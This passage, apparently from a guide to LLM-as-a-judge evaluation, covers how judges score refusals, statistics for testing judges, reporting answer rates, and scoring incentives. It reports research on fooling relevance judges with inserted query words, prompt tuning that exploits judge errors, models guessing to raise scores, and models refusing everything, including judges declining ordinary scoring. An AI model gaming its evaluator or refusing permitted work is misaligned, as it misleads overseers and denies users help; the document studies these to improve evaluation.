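In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend averaging the share of correct verdicts in each class, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 replies broke a rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other replies, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B has the higher ordinary accuracy, at 90% to 85%, but Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, at 81% to 75%. The better choice still depends on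 the use. Judge A flagged 196 replies to find 63 violations, which would be a lot of work for a team that checks every flag by hand.

The judge of the 1,000 replies has a balanced accuracy of 77% if the two classes are relevant and not relevant, and 70% if each type of reply is its own class. Both figures suggest a problem, but it takes the three-line table to show that refusals are the cause. The table needs a column for each score or label the rubric can return, so a rubric with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 needs three.

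Ranking judges by agreement figures can also put them in the wrong order. Muller and colleagues compared Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for judging, with Mixtral, the general model it was based on. Prometheus's relevance scores correlated better with GPT-4's (0.64 against 0.59), but it passed only 62% of the GroUSE relevance tests, while Mixtral passed 81%. The two rankings can differ because a judge can put replies in roughly the right order and still give the wrong score to a reply that should get exactly 0. Both models are old, but this reason still applies.

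### How many refusals may pass

The team should decide how many mistakes it can accept before it sees the results. Passing a non-answer raises the average relevance score by a predictable amount:

inflation = share of replies that are non-answers × share of those that the judge passes

In the example, this is 5% × 80%, or four percentage points. If the team is tracking only one assistant that declines 5% of questions and can tolerate an error of half a point, the judge may pass up to 10% of non-answers. For an assistant that declines 20% of questions, a judge with that 10% pass rate would add two points to the score, enough to reverse a close comparison with an assistant that always answers. The team should therefore base the limit on the assistant that declines most often.

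Refusals and missing-information statements need separate limits because a judge may treat them differently. Direct, partial and hedged answers also need a limit, because a judge could meet any limit on refusals by failing every reply that sounds doubtful, including "I think it's 14 days on a monthly plan and 30 on an annual one."

### How many refusals to collect

A small test can reveal a serious fault, but it can't establish that a judge is good. In the example, the judge passed 40 of 50 refusals. The 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate is 67% to 89%, so the rubric needs work even if the true rate is at the low end. A judge that passes 5 of 50 is harder to assess, because the interval is 4% to 21%.

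| Refusals in the test | Interval if 10% pass | Upper limit if none pass | Most that may pass to show a rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% to 30% | 16% | Too few to show it |
| 50 | 4% to 21% | 7% | 0 |
| 100 | 6% to 17% | 4% | 4 |
| 200 | 7% to 15% | 2% | 11 |
| 400 | 7% to 13% | 1% | 28 |

One hundred refusals and 100 missing-information statements are a reasonable minimum for most teams, because the judge can then make a few mistakes and still pass. The nine tests of each type in *GroUSE* are enough to find faults but not to estimate how often the judge is right, because a judge that is right only 70% of the time could still get all nine correct.

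These are Wilson intervals, which most statistics packages can calculate. The textbook formula, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small samples. If no refusals pass, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out the judge ever passing one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that, with 100 questions, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

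All these calculations assume the refusals are independent. One hundred refusals spread across ten questions provide less information than 100 refusals of 100 different questions. The test also needs refusals from every system the team wants to compare, because a judge may accept one model's style of declining more readily than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against applying one set of error rates to several models without justification.

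If 5% of live replies are refusals, people would have to label about 2,000 random replies to find 100 of them. It is quicker to search the logs for likely refusals with keywords or a draft of the judge, and label those. But the search will miss unusual wordings, which may be the ones the judge also misses. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) read the six replies out of 218 that their automatic check hadn't recognised as refusals, and found that four were refusals worded differently. Adding a few hundred randomly chosen replies helps to fill this gap. Because the resulting set has a higher share of refusals than live traffic, its overall agreement figure doesn't describe live traffic, which is another reason to report each type separately.

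The team can run a small pilot before deciding how to divide the labelling between types. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start with about ten labelled replies per class, then use the judge's error rates on those replies to decide where further labels would reduce the uncertainty most.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the team changes one feature of a reply and checks whether the verdict changes. The team doesn't need new labels, because the right verdict follows from the edit. The table uses the refund question and the complete rubric given earlier.

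| Edit | Text after the edit | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I'm not able to discuss refunds or other payment matters." | refusal, 0 |
| Insert the question's words | "I'm not able to say what the refund policy is or whether it differs for annual plans." | refusal, 0 |
| Make it longer | The original, then three sentences that repeat it in other words | refusal, 0 |
| Make it polite | "Thank you so much for asking! I'm very sorry, but I'm not able to discuss refunds." | refusal, 0 |
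| Claim success | The original, then "I hope this fully answers your question!" | refusal, 0 |
| Reword the rubric | The original reply, with "provides" for "supplies" throughout the rubric | refusal, 0 |
| Add part of the answer | "I'm not able to discuss refunds in detail, but you have 14 days on a monthly plan." | partial_answer, 0.5 |
| Change the question | The original reply to "Are you able to discuss refunds?" | answer, 1 |

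The verdict should change in the last two rows. Without those rows, a judge that gave 0 to everything would pass. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which judges kept the same verdict after edits that shouldn't matter, but also after edits that should have changed it.

The best evidence for the second row comes from research on search engines. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) inserted a search query at a random point in a string of 100 random words. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these nonsense passages "perfectly relevant", the top of a four-point scale. Two longer prompts reduced the problem, and GPT-4o was mostly unaffected. The judges overrated sensible but irrelevant passages more often than nonsense, though usually by only one point.

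The basic prompt had performed well on agreement with human assessors, so the agreement figures didn't reveal the fault. But *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) tried the same trick on two relevance judges and found little or no effect. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026) still describes the effect's generality as "insufficiently understood". None of these studies inserted words into refusals, which often contain the question's words anyway, so a team has to run the test on its own judge.

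Alaofi and colleagues also began the irrelevant passages with a sentence claiming that they contained the exact answer. Most of the larger models ignored this claim when the passage was nonsense. That is reassuring about the "claim success" row, although a cheerful closing line is subtler than an outright claim.

The team can apply each edit to all 100 refusals and count the verdicts that change, then subtract the number that change when it sends the same prompt twice. If an edit changes ten verdicts and raises all ten from 0, chance is an unlikely explanation, because ten random changes would all go in the same direction only about 0.2% of the time. If six scores rose and four fell, chance could easily explain the split.

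This way of counting, known as McNemar's test, also works for comparing two rubrics on the same replies. Equal totals can hide large differences. In Menezes and colleagues' tests, two models each wrongly refused 17 of 184 harmless questions, but no question was refused by both. Two rubrics that each miss ten refusals may likewise miss different ones, and reading those refusals may suggest a third version that catches both sets.

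### When the judge declines to score

The judge can also refuse. In the relevance task of *JudgeSense*, which uses passages from medical research on COVID-19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the requests and Claude Opus 4.7 declined about 5%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of the same prompts.

A judge is more likely to refuse to score a reply when the customer has made a dangerous request than when they have asked about refunds. This can happen even if the assistant properly refused, because the judge's prompt also contains the request. Menezes and colleagues found that their judge, a Claude model, would not score any model's replies to two of six safety questions. Their software averaged the remaining four without flagging the missing scores, and they later found the same gap in eight earlier sets of results.

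Dropping replies that the judge declines to score biases the result because they aren't a random sample. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are direct answers and 100 are refusals of dangerous requests, so the relevance score should be 90%. If the judge declines to score half of the refusals and the software drops them, the score rises to 900 out of 950, or 94.7%, which makes the assistant appear more relevant than it is.

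The same omission can make a bad judge pass its test. Suppose a judge is given 100 refusals, scores 80 of them, passes four of those and declines to score the other 20. Its pass rate on the refusals it scored is 5%, below a limit of 10%. Across all 100, the rate could be anywhere from 4%, if it would have passed none of the other 20, to 24%, if it would have passed them all, and a team should report that whole range.

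Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated a similar range for Sonnet 4.5, whose agreement with itself across two wordings could be anywhere from 49% to 75%, depending on the missing verdicts. When they compared the three Claude judges only on items that all of them had answered, the measured effect of rewording barely changed, so dropping the declined items did little harm to that comparison. But a team can't know in advance that dropping them will do little harm, and rewording a prompt can change whether the judge responds.

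The log should record one of three outcomes for every call to the judge:

- **Verdict:** the judge returned a valid label and score.
- **Declined:** the provider reports that the model refused or that a filter stopped it.
- **Malformed:** the judge replied, but the software can't read a verdict in the reply.

Merging declined and malformed calls would have been misleading for Sonnet 4.5. Of 1,000 calls on the relevance task, 583 produced verdicts, 249 were declined and 168 were malformed. A single "failed" category would make it look as if the judge couldn't follow the output format 42% of the time. Among the calls it didn't decline, the figure was 22%, which is still bad. A clearer format instruction might fix the malformed outputs but would do nothing for the declined calls.

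Declined calls are easy to miss because the provider may return them as ordinary successful responses. Anthropic marks them with the stop reason "refusal", services that follow OpenAI's format use "content_filter", and Google uses "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". Software that recognises only one provider's values will record no declined calls from the other providers' judges.

Rerunning a request may not recover a missing score. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), rerunning the failed requests to locally hosted judges at temperature 0 produced the same missing scores. These clustered in particular judges and criteria and, for one judge, in longer prompts. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) let judges return "N/A" for material they couldn't assess and reported the share of "N/A" responses separately. A relevance rubric with such an option should keep it separate from the "not applicable" score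 for refusals.

When the judge declines to score a case, the team can send it to a second judge model that has passed the same tests, or to a person if there are only a few such cases. The case shouldn't automatically get a 0. That score would be right for most of the assistant's refusals, but the judge may also decline to score a direct answer to a medical or legal question, and the assistant would then lose a point because the judge refused.

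## Reporting the scores and using them to improve a system

Once a judge has passed its tests, the team must report its labels as numbers for people who will never read the rubric. An average relevance score alone doesn't show whether the score changed because the answers improved or because the system answered fewer questions.

### Which numbers to publish together

Suppose a team runs its support assistant on a test set of 1,000 questions, 100 of which the help pages can't answer. The team then adds "Answer only if you are sure" to the assistant's prompt and runs the same questions again. On-topic answers score 1, and off-topic answers and non-answers score 0.

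| Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 900 of 1,000, or 90% | 820 of 1,000, or 82% |
| Relevance among answered questions | 810 of 900, or 90% | 779 of 820, or 95% |
| Average score, with zero for non-answers | 81% | 77.9% |
| Share of non-answers that were right | 60 of 100, or 60% | 80 of 180, or 44% |
| Share of unanswerable questions that the assistant declined | 60 of 100, or 60% | 80 of 100, or 80% |

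A team can calculate the first three rows on live traffic. The last two need answerability labels.

As in the comparison of scoring policies, the average score is the product of the two rows above it. If N is the number of questions, A the number of answers and S the sum of all scores, then non-answers add nothing to S, and

S / N = (A / N) × (S / A)

The first fraction on the right is the answer rate and the second is relevance among answered questions. The formula holds as long as everything outside A scores zero, so clarifying questions and blocked outputs belong outside A too. The team should publish the counts of both, along with the number of replies the judge declined to score.

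The average fell by 3.1 points. To find out why, the team multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other:

(−0.08 × 0.925) + (0.05 × 0.86) = −0.074 + 0.043 = −0.031

The assistant lost 7.4 points by answering less often and gained 4.3 because a larger share of its answers were on topic. If non-answers had scored 1, the same change would have looked like an improvement, with the average rising from 91% to 95.9%.

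The labels show that, of the 80 extra non-answers, 20 were to questions the help pages couldn't answer and 60 were to questions they could. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more an invented refund period harms the company than a needless "I don't know".

The share of non-answers that were right also depends on how many test questions are unanswerable. If 300 of the 1,000 questions were unanswerable and the new version behaved the same way on answerable and unanswerable questions, about three quarters of its non-answers would be right instead of 44%. Separate error rates for the two kinds of question don't depend on this mix. *RefusalBench* reports a false-refusal rate and a missed-refusal rate for each model, and some models refused more than 60% of answerable questions. In the example, the assistant's false-refusal rate rose from 4.4% to 11.1%, while its missed-refusal rate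 fell from 40% to 20%.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) shows that a system can score well overall while declining questions it should answer. It counts a reply as accurate if the model answers correctly or correctly declines. On 50 items, its method for making models abstain reached 96% to 98% accuracy, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined 10% of the answerable items. The paper also includes a test of 100 questions that the model should always decline. A model that declined everything would score 100% on it, so the test doesn't measure excess caution.

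A team that knows how often its judge mislabels replies can correct the reported non-answer rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the earlier judge that mislabels 3% of each group and reports a non-answer rate of 7.7%, the corrected rate is (7.7 − 3) / (97 − 3), or 5%. The judge's error rates are estimates too, so the corrected rate has a wider margin of error than one calculated from the number of replies alone.

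### Answered questions are a selected group

Relevance among answered questions rose from 90% to 95% in the example, but the assistant's answers may not have improved. Suppose it gave the same 820 answers as before and declined 80 questions that it used to answer, 31 of them on topic and 49 off topic. Those refusals alone would produce the rise. To check, the team can compare the two versions on the 820 questions that both answered. In this case, both versions were on topic 779 times, so the new instruction changed only which questions the assistant answered.

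The problem is larger when a system declines often. Suppose a system answers 40 of 100 questions and 38 of the answers are on topic, which gives it 95% relevance. If it had answered the other 60, anywhere from none to all of those answers could have been on topic, so its relevance over all 100 questions could be anywhere from 38% to 98%. The lower limit is the system's average when non-answers score 0, and the upper limit is its average when they score 1, so a team that publishes both gives readers the full range. The 95% doesn't show whether the system is better at staying on topic than a rival that answers all 100 questions and stays on topic in 80 of them.

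The true figure is probably below 95% if the system declines the harder questions. It could be higher if a badly worded instruction makes the system decline easy questions about refunds. The team can measure it by removing the instruction, rerunning the 60 declined questions and judging the new answers. If 45 of them are on topic, the figure for all 100 questions is 83%.

### Evaluations that keep refusals apart

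Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, describe how StrongREJECT combines its refusal check and its quality ratings into one score from 0 to 1. In outline, a refusal sets the score to zero:

score = (1 − refused) × quality

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and "quality" combines the ratings for specificity and convincingness. The average score over many replies is the share that weren't refusals times the average quality of the non-refusals, the same kind of product as the relevance score. A low average can mean that the model refused often or that it complied with useless answers, so both factors are worth publishing.

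Anthropic and OpenAI each published an evaluation of political bias in late 2025, and both evaluations measure refusals separately. Without a separate measure, a model that declined every political question could look perfectly even-handed.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, separates wrong answers from non-answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult questions to models without documents or tools, and told the models to answer only if confident. A judge then labelled each reply correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two of the measures are:

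index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right, including those it didn't answer. It is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. A model with 80 correct answers, 15 wrong ones and five non-answers has a hallucination rate of 75% (15 of 20), although only 16% of its answers (15 of 95) are wrong.

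Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score (formerly called the index) of 67. The difference between those figures implies that about 12% of its replies were wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, but answer fewer questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8%. It is a very small model, so it probably achieves that rate by declining most questions.

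A low hallucination rate is therefore good news only if accuracy is also high. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported both when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. The hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for the model's predecessor, while accuracy rose by four points. If accuracy had fallen instead, the lower rate might have meant only that the model declined to answer more often.

Jackson and colleagues point out a weakness in their index. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. None of the models came close to this, since each attempted at least 42% of the questions.

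In Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, accuracy contributes 10% of the total score and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that declined every question would get the full 5%, because it would never give a wrong answer. That seems a tolerable drawback of rewarding honesty, since the model would lose the 10% for accuracy.

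A relevance report could use a denominator like the hallucination rate's and give the share of customers without an on-topic answer who got an off-topic one. That share is 100% for Assistant A, which sent 20 off-topic answers, and 0% for Assistant B, which sent 20 missing-information statements.

### What a score rewards when it steers the system

Teams also use relevance scores to choose between prompts or to train models, so the score for a non-answer affects how the system behaves. Suppose an answer has probability q of being on topic, and a non-answer scores v. Answering scores q on average, so a system that maximises its average score answers only when q is greater than v.

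| Score for a non-answer | Behaviour that maximises the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | Answer everything |
| 0.5 | Decline when an on-topic answer is less than 50% likely |
| 1 | Decline unless an on-topic answer is certain |

Rewarding non-answers therefore breeds needless refusals, and scoring them like failures breeds guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the second argument about tests of accuracy. Most such tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, then:

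expected score of guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score of declining = 0

Guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. This holds even for a random guess at someone's birthday, which has about one chance in 365 of being right. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

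The same scoring can rank a worse model higher. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. Model A declines the other 30 and scores 70. Model B guesses on those 30, gets six right and scores 76, but it also gives 24 wrong answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, that use this scoring and give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

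Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses, so the main benchmarks need new scoring. A version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. One remedy is to subtract k points for each wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if

p − k × (1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

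With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, as in AA-Omniscience, a model should answer only when its answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. Model A still scores 70 under this penalty, but Model B drops to 52. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the test's instructions.

The calculation shows what the scoring rewards, but not how much of any model's guessing the scoring causes. GPT-6 Astra's results show that a model can give more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, so the incentive can be overcome.

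The incentive to guess is stronger with a relevance score than with an accuracy score. An invented refund period is almost always on topic, so q is close to 1 even when the assistant knows nothing about annual plans. Raising the score for non-answers to 0.5 wouldn't stop the assistant from inventing a refund period. A team tuning a system should therefore count an answer as a success only if it is both relevant and grounded, and apply the penalty to every other answer. The team also needs to set a minimum answer rate, because an assistant that declines every question avoids all the penalties.

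Tuning also exploits the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly passes non-answers that begin "I checked the help pages". A team that tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score may end up with the prompt that produces this phrase most often. To guard against this, the team can compare the winning prompt with the old one on fresh questions, using human labels or a different judge, and read a sample of the non-answers.

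### Training with competing rewards

The same problem arises in training, where a model rewarded only for safe replies to harmful requests can earn that reward by refusing everything. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, therefore trained a model on harmful and harmless requests together. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to favour those of its replies that earn high rewards. On harmless requests, the reward was the average of two helpfulness scores, one from a reward model and one from an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini.

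The model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning before its answer. For harmful requests, Kim and Kumar used two competing rewards, one for exploring harmful content in the reasoning, up to a cap, and one for giving a safe final answer. They reasoned that a model that has thought through the harmful reading of an ambiguous request can better tell whether the request is harmless, and so has less need to refuse just in case.

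Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards together and applied the sum to the whole output. This made the reasoning far more harmful than necessary, even on harmless requests, and made the answers to those requests less helpful. When they stopped training on outputs whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful instead, which defeated the purpose. Training worked once they applied each reward only to its own part of the output.

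| Model | Combined score for safety and compliance |
|---|---|
| Separate rewards for reasoning and answer | 0.930 |
| The same two rewards, added together | 0.910 |
| On harmful requests, a reward for a safe answer only | 0.892 |
| TARS 7B, an earlier and larger model | 0.909 |

Safety is the share of attacks that the model resisted, and compliance is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it didn't refuse. The combined score is their quadratic mean:

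combined = √[(safety² + compliance²) / 2]

This formula gives models with unequal safety and compliance a higher score than an ordinary average would. A model that refused everything would have a safety of 1 and a compliance of 0, and would score 0.71 instead of 0.5. A model with 1.00 for safety and 0.85 for compliance scores 0.928, almost the same as one with 0.93 for both, although it refuses about twice as many harmless requests. Kim and Kumar also plot the two rates separately, which makes such differences visible.

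The gain from 0.892 to 0.930 is modest and concerns refusals on safety grounds, not statements that information is missing. Compliance here means only that the model didn't refuse, so a team that trained an assistant this way would still need a relevance judge to catch off-topic answers.
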